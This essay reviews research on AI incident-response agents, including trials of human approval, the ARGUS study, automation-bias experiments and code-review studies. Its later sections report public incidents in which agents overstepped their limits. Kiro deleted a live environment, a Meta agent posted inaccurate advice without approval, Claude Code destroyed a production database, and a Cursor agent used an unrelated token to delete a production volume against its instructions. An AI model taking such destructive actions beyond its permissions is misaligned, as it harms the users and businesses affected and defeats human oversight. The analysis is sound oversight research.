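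In a more recent experiment with a similar design, *HardwareDx* (2026) tested a machine-learning model that chooses repairs for faulty data-centre machines. The model handled a randomly assigned 20% of the machines with Google's TPU chips and 50% of those with Nvidia's H100 chips. A system of many hundreds of rules handled the rest. The main measure was the time a machine spent in testing, diagnosis and repair before returning to service, so a wrong diagnosis that leads to another round of repairs counts against the model without anyone having to grade its explanation.

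### A trial of approved and unapproved fixes

A company could run a similar experiment to find out what human approval adds to an operations agent. The experiment would need a frequent incident with a reversible fix, such as restarting a few payment servers that keep no data of their own. Zhao and colleagues recommend replaying past incidents first, then letting the agent investigate live ones without write access. The trial should begin only if the agent's proposals are sound in both stages.

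In each eligible incident, the agent would write its diagnosis and propose a fix before software randomly assigned the incident to one of two groups. The fix would run immediately in one group and only after an engineer approved it in the other. Both groups would use the same agent, automatic safety checks and emergency stop. Incidents with a shared cause should count as one, and repeat incidents on the same service within a few days should stay in the same group, for the same reason that Narya keeps a host on one plan.

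The company should time each incident from when the fix is proposed until the service has met its objective for long enough to rule out a brief recovery. It should also count new failures in connected services and recurrences over the next month. Every incident should stay in its assigned group for the analysis, even if the engineer rejected the fix. Otherwise, approval would look good simply because the difficult cases had dropped out.

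This design can measure the share of bad actions that reviewers stop (c in the earlier formula), which is otherwise hard to observe. Suppose the trial had these invented results:

| | Fix runs immediately | Approval required |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 200 | 200 |
| Ran and helped | 180 | 171 |
| Ran and didn't help | 20 | 12 |
| Blocked by the engineer | 0 | 17 |

Because the groups are random, about 20 of the proposals in the approval group should also have been bad. Only 12 of them ran, so the engineers stopped about 8 of 20, and c is 0.4. They also blocked about 9 of 180 good fixes, so f, the share of good actions wrongly stopped, is 0.05. The calculation assumes that waiting for approval doesn't turn a good fix into a bad one. With only 200 incidents per group, the difference between 20 and 12 could be due to chance.

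The number of incidents needed depends on the outcome. For a conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

To detect a 10-minute difference in recovery time between approved and unapproved fixes, a company needs about 144 incidents per group if recovery times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Detecting an increase in harmful side effects from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 per group. A company could therefore learn that unapproved fixes are faster long before it learned whether they are safe. Even if 140 unapproved fixes caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be around 2%.

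The larger trial would take about eight months at Lenovo's volume of nearly 200 incidents a day, with 5% eligible. The company would have to keep the model, tools and permissions unchanged throughout, or analyse each version separately. Smaller companies would probably have to pool their results.

The company can't hide from engineers that an incident needs their approval, and they may check more carefully when they know someone is counting the bad actions they stop. The trial would then overestimate how many they stop in normal work. The company could reduce this effect by running the trial until approval becomes routine, and by comparing how long engineers spend on each approval at the beginning and end.

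A third group could require engineers to check the diagnosis before approving the fix. This would probably delay restarts and add little protection. It would be more useful for rollbacks of services that change many times a day, where the right action depends on which release caused the incident.

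## How engineers judge and use the explanations

Such a trial would count the bad fixes that engineers stop, but it wouldn't show why engineers believe or doubt an explanation. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, studied this at an unnamed company. They built an operations agent, ran it on ten injected faults, scored its reports and interviewed six of the company's on-call engineers. What engineers say about an explanation in an interview can differ from what they do with one during an incident. Controlled experiments have measured what students, clinicians and programmers do with wrong advice. These experiments are a better guide to behaviour, but they come from outside operations.

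### What ARGUS must find before it reports

ARGUS reaches the company's systems through MCP servers that cover Kubernetes, metrics, logs and the NATS messaging system. Every server holds read-only credentials, so the agent can't change anything, whatever commands the model issues. This puts it at L2 on the authority scale.

When an alert appears in the company's Slack channel, ARGUS first looks for matching runbooks, similar past incidents and notes on the affected subsystem. If it finds none, it notes this in the prompt, which should discourage the model from inventing something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chooses queries one at a time. Its instructions are to cite a numbered piece of evidence for each factual claim, list the signals it couldn't retrieve, and write "Unknown" where evidence is missing.

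Software rejects the model's report if it lacks a minimum set of evidence. For an alert about a program or deployment, the report needs the current state of the affected object and at least one confirming signal from logs, metrics or events. For a program that keeps crashing, it needs the program's state and its logs. When the software rejects a report, it indicates which kind of evidence is missing, and the model continues the investigation.

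This rule prevents the least supported guesses, such as blaming a release without looking at it. But it only checks which kinds of evidence the model fetched, not whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In the payment incident, the state of the payment servers and a graph of rising memory would satisfy the rule whether the model blamed the cache or the database driver. An investigation can also end without meeting the minimum, for example when the model runs out of queries.

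### Ten faults, two raters and an adjudicator

The ten faults included a crashing program, a full storage volume and a machine that stopped responding. Three of the ten raised the same alert, which fires when fewer copies of a program are running than requested. One deployment named an image tag that didn't exist, another had a health check written to fail every time, and the third ran a command with a number in a format it didn't accept. ARGUS told the three apart by reading each deployment's specification and recent events, so it wasn't just matching causes to alert names.

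Two raters scored each report on three criteria. Correctness required naming the exact mechanism, such as the specific image tag. Evidence required a cited source for every factual claim in the root-cause statement. Actionability required fixes that an engineer could run as written. An on-call engineer from the company then adjudicated the scores.

| | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
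| Correctness | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Actionability | 7 | 1 | 2 |

By the standard for correctness that Senja and colleagues set in their study, ARGUS named the correct root cause in eight of ten scenarios. They report ten out of ten, a figure that includes partly correct answers. In one such answer, ARGUS named the failing program but missed a reference to a configuration file in the program's definition. Each scenario ran only once.

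The raters agreed on 25 of the 30 scores, but the adjudicator lowered four of those 25 (the paper's table marks five). One report advised checking the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although nothing in the evidence involved Vault. Another gave a command for Amazon's image registry when the image came from Docker Hub. Both raters had passed these fixes. An evaluation without a practising engineer could easily miss such errors, and most of the offline tests used researchers, programs or language models to grade the answers.

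### Trust in the diagnosis, doubt about the fix

All six engineers used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One told the researchers, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it."

The scores are only weak evidence for treating fixes with more suspicion than diagnoses. Actionability received the only two "not met" scores, but seven reports fully met it, compared with eight for correctness. A better reason for suspicion is that a fix often depends on facts the diagnosis doesn't need. The agent could tell that an image tag was missing without knowing which registry the image came from, but it needed to know the registry to write a working command. Another reason is that a wrong command can do damage as soon as someone runs it, while a wrong diagnosis does none until someone acts on it.

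An engineer who rejects an agent's suggested fix can still be misled by its diagnosis. If the agent wrongly blames overloaded payment servers, she may write her own command instead of using the agent's, but still add servers to a system whose database is already struggling.

The interviews couldn't establish whether engineers would notice such a mistake, because the researchers showed them a selection of reports from the ten scenarios, none of which had an entirely wrong diagnosis. The engineers were also judging a tool their own company had developed, which may have made them more lenient.

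Engineers expected to save 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar NATS problems, compared with two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes ones. One engineer who had been at the company for three months found that a report on NATS gave enough background to take the next step. But someone who has never worked with NATS is also the least likely to notice an error in the report.

Another engineer could read a report out of hours and decide whether to escalate without opening a laptop. This spares engineers a lot of interrupted evenings, but if a report wrongly makes an alert look harmless, nobody may examine the system until customers complain.

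### A true diagnosis that hid the cause

One engineer described a real incident in which a scheduled job failed. ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes couldn't pull the job's image. The image was missing because a lifecycle policy, a rule that automatically deletes images, had removed it from Amazon's registry. ARGUS had no connection to AWS, so it couldn't see the policy, and nothing in its report showed that this information was missing.

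An engineer who checked this report against the evidence would have found nothing wrong, but someone could have acted on a condition earlier than the missing image. If she had uploaded the image again, the job would have run only until the policy deleted the new copy. Tran and colleagues found that models given only written descriptions of outages often restated the consequence and missed its cause. ARGUS had live telemetry but stopped at the same point because it couldn't see what had removed the image.

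The incomplete answer was still useful to one engineer who knew where to look next. After reading about the missing image in the report, the engineer skipped the usual Kubernetes checks and went straight to the AWS console. A reviewer can usefully ask why the image was missing, and keep asking why until she reaches something that somebody configured or changed.

Four of the six engineers traced the agent's failures to limits on what it could access. ARGUS lists its failed queries in a block that Slack collapses by default, but a server that doesn't exist produces no failed query to list. A fixed line such as "AWS: not connected" would have warned the reader. Senja and colleagues suggest that the agent should flag what it couldn't observe.

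### What the confidence label measures

Each report has a confidence label. In an early version, the model rated its own confidence, but its ratings varied between runs of the same scenario. Senja and colleagues replaced them with a fixed rule based on two numbers. The first is R = S/T, where S is the number of the agent's queries that returned a result and T is the total number of queries. The second is how many of the three background sources (runbooks, past incidents and subsystem notes) contributed something.

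| Share of queries that succeeded | No background source | One source | Two or three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no queries made | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Above 0 but below 0.6 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| At least 0.6 but below 1 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 | High | High | Very High |

Neither number depends on what the evidence showed. Two successful queries and two matching background documents are enough for a "Very High" rating, even if the documents describe a different problem.

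Applying the rule to the ten scenarios gives seven "Very High" labels and three "High" ones. Both partly correct diagnoses get "Very High" because every query in their investigations succeeded (20 in one, six in the other). All three diagnoses labelled "High" were fully correct. In the storage scenario, the label dropped to "High" only because Kubernetes refused an incidental query after the agent had found the cause. These results give no evidence that a higher label means a better diagnosis, though ten cases are too few to conclude that it means a worse one.

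Two of the engineers found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. Senja and colleagues explain that the label describes the evidence, whereas the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. Most people would also read "confidence: Very High" next to a root cause as a rating of how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

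One engineer with experience of high-stakes incidents warned that showing high confidence too early can "guide the team into the wrong direction". At that point the team may have several hypotheses and little evidence. If everyone investigates the hypothesis labelled high-confidence, nobody gathers the evidence that would favour another. Several engineers proposed that the agent should only lower its confidence label, when it finds a gap in its evidence, and never raise it. That would remove some false reassurance, but it wouldn't have helped with the deleted image, because the agent hadn't detected the gap.

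For a label to mean what readers expect, the company would have to record how often diagnoses with that label turned out to be right. In the ten scenarios, five of the seven diagnoses labelled "Very High" were fully correct. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

An agent can also withhold its answer when it is unsure, which is known as *selective prediction*. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in medicine. On cases where the AI's advice was inaccurate, clinicians made the right diagnosis 63% of the time alone, 53% with the advice, and 62% when the system withheld uncertain advice. The paper also reports that selective prediction increased false negatives, meaning clinicians missed more of the conditions that were present. An operations agent that withholds an uncertain diagnosis of a database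 fault could have the same effect if engineers assume its silence means the database is working.

### Engineers working with an agent

*Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's system of the same name, which executes steps from troubleshooting guides, by giving 20 on-call engineers, some of them new hires, the same five incidents. Each engineer used Nissist for some incidents and handled the others by hand. For each incident, half the engineers used Nissist and half worked by hand.

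Nissist cut the time to mitigate by 98.93% for simple incidents and 94.85% for hard ones. It finished 77.19% of the simple incidents and 52.63% of the hard ones without human help. These percentages are more precise than the study can support. The study's design implies 50 attempts with Nissist. No whole number of successes in 50 or fewer attempts gives 77.19%, so the researchers must have averaged in some way they don't describe.

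The speed also leaves little time for review. At a 98.93% reduction, an incident that took ten minutes by hand would take about six seconds, which is too short to check a log entry. That may be fine for incidents that a good guide covers, but the study doesn't show what an engineer would do if Nissist chose the wrong guide. An and colleagues didn't test the engineers with deliberately wrong advice, and they don't report how much the engineers trusted the system or whether they ever rejected a step.

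*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed eight on-call engineers at AWS through 232 tickets over 17 weeks. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted its assessment on each new ticket, typically within 36 seconds. The average time to resolve an automatic alert fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth, but was back at 8.8 days in the seventh week of the second phase. Given this rebound and the lack of a comparison group, the agent's effect on resolution time is unclear.

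The second phase came close to measuring reliance. When an engineer closed a ticket, another agent compared the first assessment with what had actually resolved the problem. Researchers could have used those pairs to count how often the assessment was wrong and how often the engineer had followed it anyway. D'Antonio and Xie instead had the agent suggest edits to the runbooks, assuming that any difference revealed a gap in them, although some differences were probably the agent's mistakes.

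### When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

To measure how people respond to wrong advice, researchers have to know which advice is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The five groups of 25 saw different kinds of explanation. Their published accuracy rates work out to these shares:

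| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People accepted an answer more often when they saw an argument for it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Seeing arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 58% and 47% could be due to chance.

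The paper claims that explanations increase "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3%. Explanations led some groups to accept more wrong answers, but the increase in right answers accepted was larger. Whether explanations help overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Most root-cause explanations resemble a one-sided argument, since the agent names a cause and lists the evidence for it. An agent could also give the best evidence against its diagnosis, much as *JustDiag!* keeps rival hypotheses on record. This would help most when an engineer can't easily check the diagnosis herself, the situation Palod and colleagues set out to simulate.

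*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation but no sources, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time. People who saw an explanation were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Engineers might likewise ask fewer questions during an incident, for example about a database. Palod and colleagues, who cite this work, add that sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

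These participants were not engineers at work, which probably matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias and found much weaker evidence for it when experts performed tasks from their own jobs. Many of the stronger results came from online workers who had no stake in the outcome. On-call engineers have a stake and know the system, but they may be tired and in a hurry.

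### Easy checks and deciding first

Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, according to research that Liu and Gao summarize. An engineer can quickly check an explanation that links to the one log entry showing a rejected password, but checking a page arguing that the payment service must be short of memory takes nearly as long as diagnosing the fault.

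The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. The approval screen for an incident fix often has the same imbalance, because approving takes one click while rejecting leaves the engineer with an outage and no plan. Showing the next-best diagnosis, or a query to distinguish between the two, would make rejecting a fix easier.

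Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to Liu and Gao. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), one of two recent studies to use this order, had people make an identification and then showed them advice from an AI. Members of the general public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. According to the researchers, the training and experience that made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice don't appear to have similarly reduced their reluctance to follow correct advice.

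In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. After seeing an AI's estimate, they abandoned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger.

These rates are low, but both studies had everyone decide before seeing the advice, so they can't show how much that order helped. The 7% is also a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher.

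An on-call engineer could write down her first guess before opening the agent's report. If they match, she has some independent support for the diagnosis, and if they differ, she knows which evidence to look for. Taking two minutes to check the graphs and make a guess does little harm during a minor incident, but during a severe outage the delay may do more harm than the guess prevents.

### What code reviewers say and what they do

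Code review is the closest of these fields to operations, because a reviewer also has to decide whether to let a machine's proposed change into a working system. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants, about half of them professional developers, each judged nine code changes with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers measured participants' trust with a questionnaire and counted how often they followed the advice.

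| Explanation | Stated trust, out of 5 | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation with reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Reasons plus details linked to lines of code | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants gave the most detailed explanation format the highest trust score but followed its advice less often than advice with brief reasons. That difference in behaviour wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a randomization error paired some code changes with certain formats more often than with others. If the difference is real, one reason may be that details give reviewers more to object to. One participant overruled the AI after finding that its argument didn't fit its recommendation.

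In this experiment, that participant was wrong. Every recommendation matched the project maintainers' decision, so disagreeing with the AI always counted as an error. The study therefore can't show whether detailed explanations help people reject bad advice, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Surveys measure only stated trust. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) at the University of Saskatchewan asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written code. Of these practitioners, 64.9% said they had lower initial trust in the AI-written changes, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for them. When some uncertainty remained, 19.4% said they would block a human-written change, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written one.

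The wording and order of survey questions can exaggerate how much less willing engineers are to accept an AI's change than a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked practitioners how willing they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation, if it had passed its automated tests. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without altering what it does, 146 were less willing to accept the AI's change than a person's, and 21 were more willing. But the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional *human* explanation, so the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit.

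Developers seem less cautious in practice. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which is a reason to keep incident reports simple. Four of the six engineers in the ARGUS study found its reports too dense to read under stress.

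*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with this code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, and the agents' changes didn't become smaller. This may be the rubber-stamping that Google's engineers expect, although reviewers could also have learned which changes were safe to approve quickly. The study didn't establish how many approved changes were bad.

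The ARGUS interviews offer limited evidence of what on-call engineers would let an agent do. The engineers wanted it to start read-only and get more authority as its output proved correct. They would then allow commands from an approved list, followed by changes that can only restrict access, with a person approving before execution. None proposed full autonomy, whereas Azure SRE Agent's incident response plans default to Autonomous mode. Changes that only restrict access can still break an application. In Microsoft's demonstration, the application failed because its database had stopped accepting connections from the internet.

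### Whether anyone has measured acceptance of wrong explanations

The studies of on-call engineers and the studies of wrong advice barely overlap:

| Study | Participants | From operations? | What it measured | Known wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senja and colleagues | 6 on-call engineers | Yes | Stated trust | No |
| An and colleagues | 20 on-call engineers | Yes | Speed and completion | No |
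| D'Antonio and Xie | 8 on-call engineers | Yes | Ticket times and runbook edits | No |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 high-school graduates | No | Observed acceptance | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | 34 people with programming experience | No | Stated trust and observed agreement | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | 239 practitioners | No | Stated trust | No |
| *Habituation at the Gate* | 400 code reviewers | No | Observed approvals | No |

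Neither the three operations studies nor Google's A/B test measured how often on-call engineers accept a wrong explanation. The value of review depends on the share of bad actions that reviewers stop, and without those measurements that share can only be guessed for on-call engineers.

A company could replay past incidents to test how well engineers catch an agent's wrong diagnoses. Engineers would read an agent's report on each incident and decide what to do, and half of them would write down their own diagnosis before reading it. Some reports would contain a wrong diagnosis. These should be mistakes that agents have really made, because invented ones may be easier to spot, and should include some diagnoses that are true but incomplete.

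The study would have to be larger than Nissist's. Suppose engineers accept around 40% of the wrong explanations on average. With 50 judgements in each group, a conventional test would reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, such as 54% against 26%. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 380 judgements per group, and more if the same few engineers supplied most of them.

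## Incidents in which an agent's diagnosis or advice did harm

Until someone runs such a study, public incidents offer some evidence of what can happen when an agent or a person acts on a mistake. They include outages at Amazon, a data exposure at Meta and databases deleted at small companies. Several of the agents were general coding assistants, not products built for incident response, but most of those that did damage directly were trying to fix something or clean it up. The public accounts rarely describe what the agent thought was wrong. In the two that describe its reasoning in detail, the mistake that did the damage was about what a command would delete, not about what had caused the fault.

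### The Kiro outage, as employees and Amazon describe it

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in mainland China. The Financial Times (FT) reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, caused the outage. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the FT that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

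A senior AWS employee told the FT that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The FT also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers didn't need the usual second approval for the change. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro usually needs sign-off from two people to push a change.

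Amazon blames the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It describes the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before any action. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objects that counting regions understates the outage, because Cost Explorer went down for the whole mainland China partition. Amazon told The Decoder that the outage was in one of the two regions there. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and in its public rebuttal it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

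The employees' account and Amazon's are largely compatible. Kiro was able to delete the environment because of its permissions, and it did so because it chose deletion as the repair. Amazon can reasonably call the permissions the root cause, since they were an early condition that someone could have corrected. But an engineer with the same excess permissions would still have needed a reason to delete a live environment, and Amazon's statements don't give Kiro's reason.

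It is therefore unclear whether Kiro misdiagnosed the fault. It may have identified the fault correctly but chosen a remedy suited to a test system, where rebuilding everything is often the quickest way to remove a bad setting. Kiro's queries and its explanation at the time could settle this, but neither is public.

The FT also reported a second incident, which involved another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon. In these statements, Amazon disputed where the incident happened but didn't deny that it happened.

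After the December Kiro outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A reviewer who approves only the access may not know what an agent will later do with it. To prevent a repeat of the outage, the reviewer would have to see the proposed deletion.

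### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the FT's reporting that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, and the FT saw both versions. Amazon may have wanted to hide the connection, or someone may have checked it and found it wrong.

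According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI". As with Kiro, it blames the lack of a limit on the damage, saying its systems allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. The missing limit clearly mattered, but the AI tool's advice also contributed to the incident.

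Neither Roytburg's article nor Amazon's account supports her headline, which attributes the six-hour outage to this advice. Amazon describes the week's incidents as separate and unrelated. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon attributed an outage that month with the same symptoms to "a software code deployment". Amazon hasn't identified the incident in which the engineer followed the advice, so nobody outside the company can tell how much harm it did.

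It is also unclear whether the advice included a diagnosis. The engineer could have asked why something was failing or how to change a setting. The ARGUS agent must cite a numbered piece of evidence for each factual claim. A similar rule might not have caught this mistake, because in either case the tool could have cited the wiki page. Amazon's word "inferred" could also mean that the tool drew a conclusion the page didn't support even when it was current.

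Accounts of what Amazon changed also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this and says it updated its internal guidance. Roytburg cites a CNBC report on a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, who wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. The note doesn't settle the dispute, because Amazon could add that friction without requiring a senior engineer's approval.

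### Which safeguard would have stopped each

The agent reportedly acted by itself in the Kiro outage, but in the retail incident the tool gave its advice to an engineer, who could have rejected it.

| Safeguard | Kiro outage | Retail incident |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Almost certainly, if they had excluded deleting the environment | Perhaps, if the engineer's own access had been narrower |
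| A second approver | Probably, if she had seen the proposed deletion | Uncertain, since she might have relied on the same wiki |
| Dated sources | Nothing suggests that an old source was involved | Possibly, if the engineer had noticed the date and checked further |
| A check of the diagnosis | Unknown, because Kiro's reasoning isn't public | Probably, if the check had compared the advice with the current system |

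Narrower permissions are the most dependable safeguard against an outage like Kiro's because they work even when nobody is paying attention. They can get in the way when engineers need to rebuild an environment, but AWS could keep that option for people and give agents fewer permissions than their operators.

A second approver could probably have stopped Kiro without investigating the original fault. She would only have needed to know that customers were using the environment and that Kiro was about to delete it. The retail mistake would have been harder to catch this way, because a wrong instruction from a wiki can look ordinary. A second engineer would have helped only if she knew the page was out of date or checked the system herself.

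Showing the date of a source is easy, but the date doesn't establish whether the source is correct. Checking each important claim against the live system would be safer. For example, if a wiki page says that traffic no longer reaches a server, an agent can count the server's requests before advising anyone to switch it off.

### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

A similar incident at Meta became public in March 2026. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, one employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and another used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the second employee's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an employee then acted on the answer, which was inaccurate. For almost two hours, Meta employees had access to company and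 user data that they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and said nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, stressed that the agent only answered a question. Clayton said the employee knew from a disclaimer that the answer came from a bot, and would have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". This is probably true, but the disclaimer wasn't enough, because labeling an answer as written by AI doesn't identify which statement to check.

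The agent's ability to post also mattered. If the answer had gone only to the employee who requested it, that person could have reviewed it before anyone else used it. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a similar gap, because its standard approval prompt doesn't cover posting to Teams. A message usually does less damage than a command, but a company that classifies every message as harmless overlooks the risk that readers may act on it.

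Neither account gives the original question, so it isn't clear whether the agent misdiagnosed a fault or gave wrong instructions. Either way, an agent without write access to the affected system could cause harm because a person with access followed its advice.

### How a cleanup deleted an online course platform

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code mistakenly deleted the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club's online courses. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. Engineer Alexey Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

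Grigorev was setting up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started to build a second copy of the course platform. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources and asked the agent why. The agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. He stopped the process and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

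While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`, explaining that this was a cleaner way to delete the duplicates because Terraform had created them. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so Terraform deleted that too.

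The agent's diagnosis was correct. Its later argument was also reasonable, except that it assumed the state file listed only duplicates, which would have been true before the agent replaced the file. Fortune (2026) names a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the same command would have spared the course platform if the old state file had stayed on the old computer.

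Terraform can show a plan of what it will delete before deleting anything. Grigorev could have caught the error by finding the production database in that plan, without investigating anything else. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

The deletion also removed the automatic snapshots he had expected to restore. AWS support staff found one that wasn't visible in his account and recovered the database 24 hours later. He has since added backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and software that tests recovery every night by restoring a copy and running a query on it.

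Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. But earlier in the project, the agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent was right about the design and the diagnosis but wrong about one command, so he would have done better to trust it more on the design and less on the command.

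### A credential error and a deleted volume

Two months later, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database to a single command, according to its founder's post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but the volume contained production data.

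The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion happened on 24 April 2026. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and some rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the rest from payments, calendars and emails.

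In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway later recovered all the data. He explains that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Crane says that customers couldn't limit what a token was allowed to do, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

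After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments used the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but the model produced it in answer to an owner who had just lost his database, so it may not reflect what led the agent to delete the volume. The log of tool calls should show whether the agent looked up the volume or read Railway's documentation, but not whether it "guessed".

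The agent probably misdiagnosed the problem, since neither account explains why deleting storage would fix mismatched credentials. Abdelwahab describes the original problem as unrelated to the deletion. But the misdiagnosis doesn't explain the scale of the damage. If only staging had used the volume, PocketOS would have lost some test data through the same poor reasoning, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

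The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, although the rule it quoted was about git, a version control tool. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the limits. Both companies' accounts support his conclusion. A token limited to domain names would have blocked the deletion, whatever the agent had concluded about the credentials.

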